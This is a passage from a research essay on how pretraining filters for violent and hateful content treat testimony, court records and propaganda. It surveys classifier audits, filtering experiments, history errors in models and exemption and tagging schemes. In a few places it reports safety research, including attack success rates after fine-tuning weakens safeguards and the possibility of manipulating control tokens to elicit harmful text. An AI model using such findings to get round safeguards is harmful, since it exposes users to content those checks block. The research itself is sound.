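A definition of violent content that excludes reporting is fairly easy to write. In *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025), labellers do not mark a post as violent if it only reports an act. But those labellers were people reading social media posts, and the rule is harder for a classifier to apply to a long page that quotes a witness, a killer and a judge.

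### Why precision falls on the real web

HarmFormer's precision of 59% would probably be much lower on ordinary web pages. Its training and test sets excluded most safe pages so that the model would see enough of the other kinds. Pages that promote hate or violence are rare on the web, and even a small error rate on all other pages produces many false positives.

In a hypothetical set of a million pages, 0.2%, or 2,000, are toxic for hate and violence. A filter with HarmFormer's recall of 44% would remove 880 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 998,000 pages, it would remove another 9,980. Of the 10,860 pages removed, 880 would be toxic, a precision of about 8%.

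In general, if *p* is the share of pages that are toxic, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same filter, and only the share of toxic pages changing, a million pages give these results:

| Share truly toxic | Toxic pages removed | Other pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 44,000 | 9,000 | 83% |
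| 1% | 4,400 | 9,900 | 31% |
| 0.2% | 880 | 9,980 | 8% |

On a balanced test set, half toxic and half not, this filter would have a precision of 98%, and a developer might conclude that it rarely makes mistakes. To reach even 59% precision on the million web pages, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one page in 1,600.

An audit of a real filter found a similar problem. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a large web collection with a classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, which rates pages from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rate 975 of the pages that had scored 5. Claude gave only 2.7% of them the same score and rated 61% as benign. It rated the remaining 36% or so in between, so the classifier was not always wrong to flag some harm. Claude also lowered the rating of 85%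 of the pages that had scored 3 and 98% of those that had scored 4.

The audit was limited because Minder and colleagues used a model instead of people to check pages. They also sampled only pages with scores of 3 or more, so they could not tell how many harmful pages the classifier had missed. The results still matter because the team treated every page in that range as harmful. Those pages held 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the collection, and the team excluded them from one comparison model's training.

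The pages wrongly flagged in the audit were typically domain registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets, not testimony. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a filter removes much of the historical record. By the Common Crawl figure, about 12,000 of the illustrative million pages would be topical for hate and violence. If the filter's mistakes fell evenly on all kinds of page, it would remove about 120 of these topical pages, or 1%. If all its mistakes fell on topical pages, it would remove 9,980, or 83%. Its precision would be 8% in both cases. Since reporting pages caused most of HarmFormer's errors in testing, the true loss is probably well above 1%, but no published figure shows where it lies between 1% and 83%.

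Having a second model check the results reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched 200,000 documents from Dolma for extremist text. Google's Gemma 4 flagged between 195 and 301 documents, depending on which of three definitions of extremism it used, and GPT-4o mini agreed on 150 to 176 of them. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both models had flagged. Ten were extremist, and six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. But four were news articles about extremist or terrorist events, and one argued against extremism.

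Another four texts were political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, which Mattheis could not classify without more local knowledge. Thirty texts are too few to estimate an error rate. But many records of atrocities come from places that the people who build and check these filters know little about. In texts from those places, even an expert reader may be unable to tell a threat from a report of one.

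### What people would have kept

Another way to judge a filter is to show people what it flagged and ask whether they would remove it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, using sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned gender or regional origin. They tested the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, as well as three guardrails, which are models that check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies.

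Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could explain what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. In 16 cases they chose to keep a sentence because it was first-person testimony, which none of the four filters can take into account.

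The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters on the web, because the researchers deliberately chose more of the sentences on which the systems disagreed, and people are more likely to reject a verdict on a disputed sentence than on an obvious one. The students were also judging something other than toxicity, since someone can find a sentence hateful and still think that removing it would do more harm than keeping it. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect.

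The audit was not about atrocities either. The 16 pieces of testimony could be about almost anything, and the students saw single English sentences without the surrounding text. The audit is good evidence that filters flag a lot of text that thoughtful readers would keep, but much weaker evidence about how filters treat war-crimes testimony.

Some of its other figures cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Among those sentences, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the ones that mentioned Central Americans. This doesn't mean that the list would remove nearly everything written about, say, the civil war in El Salvador.

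The earlier benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier avoids that problem because it started from unfiltered text. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose names the filters removed. A list of sexual words could plausibly also remove accounts of sexual violence in war, where many of the victims are women. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it counted only people whom the researchers could match to Wikipedia entries, which most massacre victims don't have.

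The same filters also let hateful text through. In the 2026 audit, one guardrail found toxic language or harmful portrayals of people in 2,948 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged.

### Images and video

A filter for images usually has less information to use than a filter for text. If it analyses only the picture, it may give nearly the same score to a killer's photograph of bodies and a forensic investigator's photograph of the same bodies. The photographs differ in their caption, source and purpose. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 removed some harmless images, but OpenAI did not report how many of these were news or historical photographs.

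Developers also have little incentive to keep a disputed picture. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared image generators trained with different amounts of unsafe material and found that filtering had a negligible effect on image quality. Such quality measures don't test whether a generator can depict a historical event accurately, so a developer who relied on them would not notice if filtering had reduced that ability. However, generators trained without unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Removing every doubtful photograph therefore can't eliminate unsafe output, which weakens the case for removing the last few.

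Even less seems to be public about filters for video. A developer could apply an image classifier to individual frames, but that would leave out the narration and dates that YouTube's exception for documentary material depends on. A video with a careful spoken explanation would then be no more likely to pass the filter than the killer's raw upload.

### What developers say about their violence filters

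Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. Some earlier teams, including C4's, published both their filters and the filtered data. Later teams often wrote only a sentence or two about filtering. In its report on the Gemma models, Google said that filters removed "harmful or low-quality content" but defined neither term. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering training data for harm in the reports on Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

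DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has since published a general account of how it trains its models. According to the South China Morning Post, it did so while the Chinese government was increasing its oversight of the industry. The company uses filters to "automatically screen and remove raw data containing hate speech, pornography, violence, spam", and material that may infringe other people's rights. Read literally, a rule against data "containing" violence would cover most testimony about a massacre. The filters probably don't work that literally, but DeepSeek gives no definition, threshold, error rate or exception that would let anyone check. The manual review it mentions is for finding statistical bias in its data, not for deciding whether the filters removed a page by mistake.

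A developer may also have no specific filter for violence. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a large open model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered the text for personal data and for "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual material and sometimes gore. It left detectors for individual kinds of harm to future work. Testimony about killings may be more likely to stay in the training data under this approach than under DeepSeek's, unless it describes rape or names the victims.

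Apertus is unusual in having a published cut-off, though even that doesn't show how much testimony the filter removed. Reflection AI used separate methods to select and keep valuable science, mathematics and code.

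## What is lost when violent history is left out of training, and how does that differ from a takedown?

If a museum publishes the survivor's testimony from the imaginary massacre on its website, and a developer's filter then drops the page from a training collection, the filter destroys no evidence. The page stays online, where a historian can still cite it. A prosecutor can still ask the museum for the original, and Common Crawl still has its own copy.

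Exclusion from training differs from a takedown in other ways too:

| | Takedown by a platform | Exclusion from training |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Leaves public view, and may be the only copy | Stays where it was |
| Notice | The uploader can usually see that it has gone | Usually nobody outside the company knows |
| Appeal | Open to the uploader | Usually none |
| Correction | Possible at any time, though often late | Mostly has to wait for the next training run |
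| Who loses | People looking for that item | People who ask the model about the event, or use it to search and sort records |

An intact original is less useful if people stop visiting it. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by scholars and museum staff, reports that almost 80% of arts and cultural organisations had fewer visits from ordinary web searches in the first half of 2025. Over the first nine months of that year, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia got far more visitors from ChatGPT than a year earlier. Nobody can tell how many others read ChatGPT's answer and never clicked through to the museum.

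Filters are probably not the main reason that models miss historical records, though, because they can only remove material that is available for training. According to the same collection, major libraries have typically put less than 10% of their holdings online, and archives and museums even less. Copyright also covers most of the holdings.

### Knowledge that general tests miss

Nobody seems to have measured what a model fails to learn when a filter removes accounts of atrocities, but researchers have measured this for dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of words common in writing about biological threats.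 This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

The filtered models scored close to chance on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on four general tests, except that the model with the strictest filter scored slightly lower on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects. In its post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the work, rounds the blocklist's share to 10% of the data and concludes that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

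The general scores support that reading, but the experiment also shows that they are a poor guide to what a model knows about any one subject. The models lost nearly all the specialised knowledge that the biology test measures, yet their general scores hardly changed. Apart from MMLU, the general tests cover everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage and choosing the most likely continuation of a scene. A model could do well on all of these without having learned anything about the Khmer Rouge.

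MMLU does include history, but rare events barely affect a broad average. On a test of 10,000 four-option questions, five might concern one massacre. If a model that used to answer all five correctly now has to guess, it loses 3.75 correct answers on average, and its score falls by less than 0.04 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice.

A filter can also remove every mention of an event that appears on only a few pages. If it randomly removes half of all pages about atrocities, an event with three pages has a one in eight chance of losing all of them. With ten pages the chance is about one in a thousand, and for the Holocaust it is effectively zero. The real risk for small events is probably higher, because pages about the same massacre often share vocabulary and come from the same few websites, so a filter that removes one is likely to remove the others.

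Knowledge filtered out of training may be hard to restore later. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. Developers want this result for knowledge about weapons, but it also suggests that a short course of extra training may not fully make up for a filter's mistakes with historical material.

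Supplying the text in the prompt works better. Given a summary containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A chatbot with web search may therefore answer correctly about a massacre missing from its training data, as long as it searches and finds a museum's page rather than a denier's.

In a similar experiment, Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents, so a shortage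 of data cannot explain the difference.

The Anthropic team also tested ordinary chemistry and biology, because a filter that removes too much would most likely damage knowledge of the subjects closest to its target. For a filter aimed at violence, the closest subject is the history of violence. Neither experiment tested knowledge of that history, and there was little reason to, since their filters had other targets.

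### Recognising hate and violence

A filter can also make a model worse at detecting the material it removes. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some of them, the researchers removed pages from C4 that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective, the toxicity scorer. Models trained on heavily filtered data produced less toxic text, but were also worse at identifying it, even after further training on labelled examples. Their answers to questions that had nothing to do with toxicity got worse too:

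| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic pages instead | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the lower scores may reflect the smaller amount of data. But the model in the last row improved after losing 8% of its data, which suggests that the amount of data is not the whole explanation. That model was also the best at detecting toxicity. Still, the loss from a mild filter was negligible, and these models were small by today's standards.

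Books, which include many memoirs of atrocities, show the trade-off. They had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, another training collection, and were also the longest and most readable documents. Leaving them out removed only 7% of the data and made the model's output less toxic, but it also made the model worse at detecting toxicity and lowered its question-answering scores by 2.7%.

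Developers do further training after pretraining, partly to make a model less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic data makes that correction easier. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is less toxic:

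| Correction | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before correction but less toxic under every correction. Strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than the other model's, so weak steering, which damaged both about equally, is the fairer comparison. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than roughly 10% of the training data.

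Li and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for abuse may lie close to those for harmless ideas, so pushing the model away from abuse damages the harmless ideas as well. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is less direct: simple classifiers could read toxicity from their internal activity slightly more accurately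 when the training data included 4chan.

More recent results are mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes its findings as consistent with the idea, found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems improved models more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and finds that having no filter can be best for language models, though it concerns data quality in general, not violence. By contrast, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the toxic 3.39% of sentences made small models clearly less biased and only slightly less capable. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance just as much, so the loss came from having less text, not from losing toxic text in particular. The experiment did not test how easily developers could correct the models afterwards, which was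 Li and colleagues' main point.

Recognising a subject may also be easier than recognising an attitude towards it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained without medical text could still identify such text almost as well as an unfiltered model. It suggests that a model can do this by detecting that the text is unfamiliar, but that toxicity is harder to judge because the same words appear in harmless contexts. By the same reasoning, a model trained on little violent text might recognise that a page is about a massacre but fail to tell whether the page condemns or celebrates it.

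To reconcile these findings, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but poorly against general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues did reduce toxic output by filtering, so the distinction can't be absolute. But if it is broadly right, a violence filter that catches testimony would be good at removing names, dates and places but less reliable at changing how the model behaves.

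None of these experiments added or removed testimony. Training on abusive forum posts may help a model recognise abuse without teaching it anything about Rwanda, so Li and colleagues' results support keeping some of the propaganda more strongly than keeping the survivor's account. Testimony could plausibly help a model distinguish quoting a threat from making one, but this is untested.

### What models get wrong about genocides

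Several teams have tested finished models on the history of atrocities. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2024 about common denialist claims concerning the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–1933 in Soviet Ukraine) and the genocides in Cambodia and Rwanda. They asked each question in English and in another relevant language. Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong: 2 on the Holodomor, 5 on the Holocaust, 10 on Rwanda and 20 on Cambodia.

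Of the models' 20 wrong answers about Cambodia, 18 were in Khmer. In English they got only two of 45 answers wrong, about the same rate as for the Holocaust. The models had apparently learned much of the history but could not give it reliably to people who asked in Khmer, a language that makes up about 0.12% of web content. Some of the wrong answers in Khmer were nonsense, such as "Angkor Wat" in response to a question about who committed the genocide. Others repeated propaganda, blaming Vietnam or describing the Khmer Rouge as patriots.

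Removing one Khmer page may therefore do more harm than removing one English page about the same event. Apertus does not score toxicity in languages with little data, so it may have kept some of the pages that were most useful for training its model.

Older chatbots did much worse. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) analyses answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, collected from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in September 2023. Even the best combination of chatbot and language produced accurate answers only about half the time. The chatbots were usually right about Babyn Yar, where the Germans killed about 33,000 Jews in September 1941, but less accurate about the Lviv pogrom and the Liubar massacre, which also took place in 1941. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented details, sometimes including quotations from witnesses who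 never existed. All three products have changed greatly since then, so the difference in accuracy between famous and obscure events is more informative than the error rates.

Omissions are harder to notice than fabrications. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five mid-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries, using tasks such as writing a museum label or a textbook passage. Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of responses departed from the factual account. Few of these endorsed an outright falsehood. More often they treated the factual account and a competing one as equally valid, or they left out or softened the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as population displacement during a conflict.

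Those percentages are approximate because no historians helped write the reference accounts and other models did the grading, although those models agreed with most human raters on 86% of a small sample. The differences between countries are even less reliable. Iran had the highest rate, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event.

These audits can't show what caused the errors. A wrong answer about Liubar might come from a filter, a shortage of digitised sources, denialist pages in the training data or later training that taught the model to avoid harsh language. Ortu and colleagues mention thin documentation in English as one possible cause. I found no experiment that isolates the effect of filtering. Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with accounts of atrocities and one without, and test both on that history.

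The practical loss probably depends on who is using the model. An archivist who wants to sort 10,000 witness statements can give them to the model, so it does not need to have seen them in training, but it does need to have learned their vocabulary. Ulloa and colleagues asked two of their Khmer questions in two versions, one using "yuon", a derogatory word for Vietnamese people. A model used to search Khmer Rouge propaganda would need to know that word, and a filter for slurs may remove many of the pages it could learn the word from.

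### The case for leaving testimony out

A woman who described her rape to a museum interviewer may have agreed to let students watch the recording, but that does not mean she agreed to let a company use it to build a text generator. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, the historian Jana Keck describes a "deeper discomfort" with using Holocaust victims as training material. Nazi persecution relied on turning people into lists, photographs and numbers. Keck asks whether merging traces of the victims with millions of unrelated images, often without consent, strips the victims of their history again. Keck is writing mainly about image generators, but the worry applies to written testimony too.

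Consent is also hard to withdraw. A museum can take an interview off its website as soon as a survivor asks, but a developer can't easily remove it from a trained model. Chen and colleagues note that methods for removing information after training often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. Wrongly including a testimony is therefore about as hard to correct as wrongly excluding one, and for private testimony it may well be the worse mistake. People can still read an excluded page at the museum, whereas a model trained on the page may memorise passages and repeat them to strangers, perhaps with the survivor's name but without the museum's explanation. Little seems to be known about how often this happens with testimony.

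However, a violence filter is a poor way to protect survivors' privacy. When Stranisci and colleagues ran a guardrail on sentences that had passed all four of their pretraining filters, about a third of its warnings concerned privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect. Longpre and colleagues found that pages with high toxicity scores were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to contain personal details in the Pile, but not in C4. A toxicity filter could keep a calm statement that gives a witness's name and village and remove an anonymous account full of quoted threats.

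Leaving testimony out of training data may also make models more likely to invent it. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, argue in the Holocaust collection that models without suitable sources make up plausible names and accounts. Bard's invented witnesses are consistent with this claim, though nobody has shown that filtering caused them.

Propaganda is a separate problem. There is no survivor to protect in the leaflet that praises the imaginary massacre, but a model trained on enough similar leaflets may start to write them. Adding 10% 4chan data raised the toxicity score of Li and colleagues' uncorrected model by about eight points. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked models for the revisionist version of history, 80.7% to 96.9% of responses departed from the facts. Filtering might stop a model from repeating such claims unprompted but would do less against a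 user who supplies the false story, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use what is in the prompt.

The argument for exclusion is strongest for testimony by identifiable people who never agreed to wide publication. It is much weaker for court judgments, news reports and histories, which were published so that people would know what happened.

### Which platform lessons apply to training data?

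Platforms often caused harm by acting slowly or by removing the only copy of something. Training filters rarely cause harm in either way. The video from Sudan lost most of its value as a warning because of delay, but a model that finishes training months after an event could not have warned anyone about it. Developers also don't need custody logs or evidence lockers for pages that are still online.

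A takedown may remove the only record of a killing, whereas a model that never sees one page can learn the same facts from others. Leaving out one more account of Auschwitz would make very little difference to what the model learns, but leaving out one of only three pages about a village massacre might make a great deal. Meta's newsworthiness allowance favoured posts that attracted attention, while an exception for training data would do most good for events that hardly anyone has written about.

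Training filters, like platform moderation, can fail because the rule is bad or because it is badly enforced. A more accurate filter does not help testimony that the rule itself bans. Platforms have had trouble with Arabic, and developers are also likely to make more mistakes in languages that few of their staff can read.

Individual review would be even less practical for training data than it was for Meta, which granted 17 allowances for graphic content in a year. The Olmo developers had 9.7 billion pages left after removing duplicates. If 3.5% of those discussed hate or violence without promoting it, as in FineWeb, about 340 million pages might need protection.

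Appeals against takedowns helped some uploaders, and they also showed outsiders that the platforms were making mistakes. The Syrian Archive's monthly checks for missing videos revealed mistakes too. Nobody complains when a training filter removes a page, and outsiders can't check a closed training collection for missing pages, so the filter's mistakes will probably stay hidden unless the developer looks for them.

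## What exceptions can be built into a pretraining filter?

Nobody can review 340 million pages by hand, so an exception to a training filter has to be a rule that software can apply. Some exceptions determine whether a document stays in the collection. Others keep the document but change what the model learns from it, or store it where the model can retrieve it without having trained on it.

### Exempting trusted sources

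A developer can do the reverse of a domain blocklist by listing courts, archives, museums and truth commissions whose documents skip toxicity filters. Software checks each document's source against the list before any of those filters run. The check takes almost no computation, but people have to choose the sources and keep the list current. The exemption also needs to cover quality filters, which might otherwise drop a roughly translated testimony.

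Court records show why a document's source can be a better guide to whether to keep it than its toxicity score. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) gathered about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources. They also ran four toxicity scorers on quotations from the US Supreme Court. One quotation came from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the court described a law against interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Another came from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which held that the descendants of enslaved Africans were not citizens. All four scorers rated the *Loving* quotation as more toxic, perhaps because the language of *Dred Scott* is old-fashioned. With a cut-off of 0.6, a filter using either of two of the scorers would delete the *Loving* quotation but keep the one from *Dred Scott*.

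Modern court records also need less filtering than most text. Judges and lawyers in most English-speaking countries risk professional sanctions for using racist epithets, so Henderson and colleagues expect the slurs in recent judgments to be mostly quotations. Legislators, whose debates are also in the collection, face no such rules, and neither did the judges who decided *Dred Scott* in 1857. An exemption for courts therefore keeps *Dred Scott* as well as *Loving*, and an exemption for archives keeps the propaganda they hold. A historian would want all of these texts, but the exemptions give the model no sign that one text condemns what another promotes.

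The text around an offensive quotation may show that the author doesn't endorse it, if the model reads enough text at once. Some widely used models in 2022 could read only 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. Henderson and colleagues warned that if an offensive quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn it as if the author had meant it. They expected the problem to shrink as models read longer passages, and it has. TypewriterLM, a small research model from 2026, reads 8,192 tokens at a time.

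TypewriterLM is also an example of exemption by source. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, 97.7% of it from Harvard's library. The cleaning they describe targets scanning errors and traces of the modern world, not offensive language. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), which documents the Harvard collection, carries a notice about harmful language in the books and the library's catalogue entries. The *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025) goes further by including North Korean state media, with its propaganda and cult of personality. Its compilers document each text's source in detail and say they included this material for linguistic analysis only. These are all research projects, and a company with a public chatbot might well be less willing to leave so much in.

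### Why the list favours well-funded archives

An archive is useful to a developer only if its holdings exist as clean digital text, with a known origin and clear rights. Producing that text is expensive. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) turned 1.47 million newspaper scans from Boston Public Library into 16.3 billion tokens. They estimated that transcription alone would have cost $250,000 to $800,000 with leading commercial models. They avoided most of that cost by running smaller models on their own hardware, including one they trained on 1,020 pages that people had marked up or corrected. Harvard and a large city library had the staff to do this, but volunteers with a hard drive full of phone videos probably would not.

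The coverage is also geographically uneven. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. Their cultural heritage texts come only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, and most of their legal texts come from the same places. Relying on expired copyright also favours old material, so a Syrian's account of events in 2013 would rarely qualify, wherever she had deposited it.

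Exempting a list of web addresses also works poorly for people who film their own war, because they mostly publish on someone else's website. Exempting YouTube to keep Syrian journalists' videos would also exempt whatever their killers posted there. The journalists' work could qualify only through an archive such as Mnemonic, which already records where each item came from. A developer could make this easier by admitting archives based on how well they document their sources, regardless of size or fame, though this would still leave out any material that nobody had saved.

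Official status is a poor substitute for such documentation. A government whose soldiers carried out a massacre may well run the national archive, while survivors may publish their accounts on a blog. If the developer exempts material from state institutions by default, the government's denial will stay in the training data, but the survivors' testimony can still be removed.

### Sorting accounts of violence by content

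A filter can instead put topical content in a separate class and keep it, regardless of who published it. This costs roughly as much as any other classifier, but classifiers that use three labels often confuse reports of violence with promotion of it.

A third label also has no effect unless the developer treats it differently from the other two. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, has a "controversial" label for text whose safety depends on context or policy. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe because their audit needed a yes-or-no verdict. That was reasonable for comparing systems, but a developer who did the same in a training pipeline would effectively have only two labels.

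The most detailed attempt to sort historical text is *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which describes a filter for Common Corpus, whose books and newspapers date mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A classifier trained on modern web text had done badly on these. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, a word that common blocklists treat as an insult always meant a female dog or another animal.

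Arnett and colleagues gave each passage five scores from 0 to 3, one for violence and one each for discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. A score of 0 covers text that mentions violence objectively. A 1 means the text hints at bias or violence, a 2 means it expresses bias openly without spreading it, and a 3 means it promotes hatred or calls for violence. A survivor's plain account of a massacre should get 0 under these definitions.

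People labelled only 15 passages, which the team used to compare three language models and refine the instructions. Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and was the most likely to refuse the task, while GPT-3.5 often scored too low. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, agreed most closely with the human labels, so the team used it to label two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. The team then trained a much smaller classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of those labels. Celadon can score 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours on the same hardware.

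Violence was the problematic dimension because Llama and the other models were very sensitive to any description of a violent event, even though the scale was meant to let such descriptions pass. In Celadon's training data, which the team had rebalanced to include more flagged passages, 36% scored above 0 for violence, compared with 2% to 12% for the other dimensions. The paper's worked examples are also inconsistent. A witness's account of finding a child in a yard gets 1 for violence, with a comment that it does not promote or incite violence, while a news item in which a man knocks out two others with a hammer gets 0.

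Celadon gave the same violence score as Llama about 80% of the time, and when their scores differed, it was usually by only one point. That figure measures agreement with Llama, so it would not reveal Llama's own mistakes.

The team set lenient thresholds to allow for oversensitivity:

| Total of the five scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 from one dimension alone, or 4 to 6 | Keep, with a written content warning |
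| 7 or more | Pass to a language model, which rewrites what it finds toxic |

No dimension can add more than 3 points, so violence alone never leads to rewriting. A graphic testimony that wrongly gets the maximum for violence receives a warning but is not rewritten. But if the survivor also quotes the killers' insults about her ethnicity and religion, the total could reach 7, which is enough for rewriting. The leaflet could score only 6, with 3 for violence and 3 for ethnic hatred, and stay in the collection with a warning.

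Langlais and colleagues report applying toxicity filtering to the public-domain texts in Common Corpus. Celadon was built for that collection, so this pipeline or a similar one has probably processed hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Tags and content warnings

Tagging keeps the whole document and adds a label. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Llama writes the label as a short text in the language of the passage, explaining why the content might be harmful. It can also conclude that the content isn't harmful. The team did not tell Llama which dimension had triggered the flag, to avoid biasing its answer. Historians would probably prefer tagging to any other treatment of the leaflet, because it keeps the original wording and the warning can explain it. However, writing a warning for every flagged passage takes much more computation than scoring it. Arnett and colleagues measured how well Celadon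 classifies text, but not how the warnings affect a model trained on them.

A simpler label is a single special token. *Safety Pretraining* inserted one at random positions in text that its classifier had rated unsafe, until it made up 5% of the passage. The model learns to associate the token with unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the token is to come next after each of several possible continuations, and discards the half where it is most likely.

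The researchers tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters, together with several other changes to the data. They then trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but often weakens a model's safeguards, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
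| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| With dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| With texts that teach why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| With the special token | about 8% |

Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before. Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to misuse than training on everything, which is another reason to doubt that removal is always the cautious choice. Timing also mattered, as the rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the token only after pretraining.

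Using a single token is a problem for records of atrocities, because testimony and propaganda would get the same tag. A procedure that steers the model away from that token would steer it away from both kinds of text. A user who asked about an atrocity might then get a vaguer answer than the training data could support. Separate tokens for testimony and propaganda might solve this, but only if the classifier can tell them apart, and the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* rated many spam pages and safety data sheets as very harmful. A wrong tag still does less damage than a wrong removal, because the text stays in the training data.

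According to Arnett and colleagues, Google tagged part of the training data for PaLM 2, its main language model in 2023, with control tokens based on toxicity scores from Perspective. A control token signals what kind of text comes next, so the developer can later use it to request less toxic text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that a model trained this way still learns to write harmful text. Anyone who can download the model may be able to manipulate the signal to produce it.

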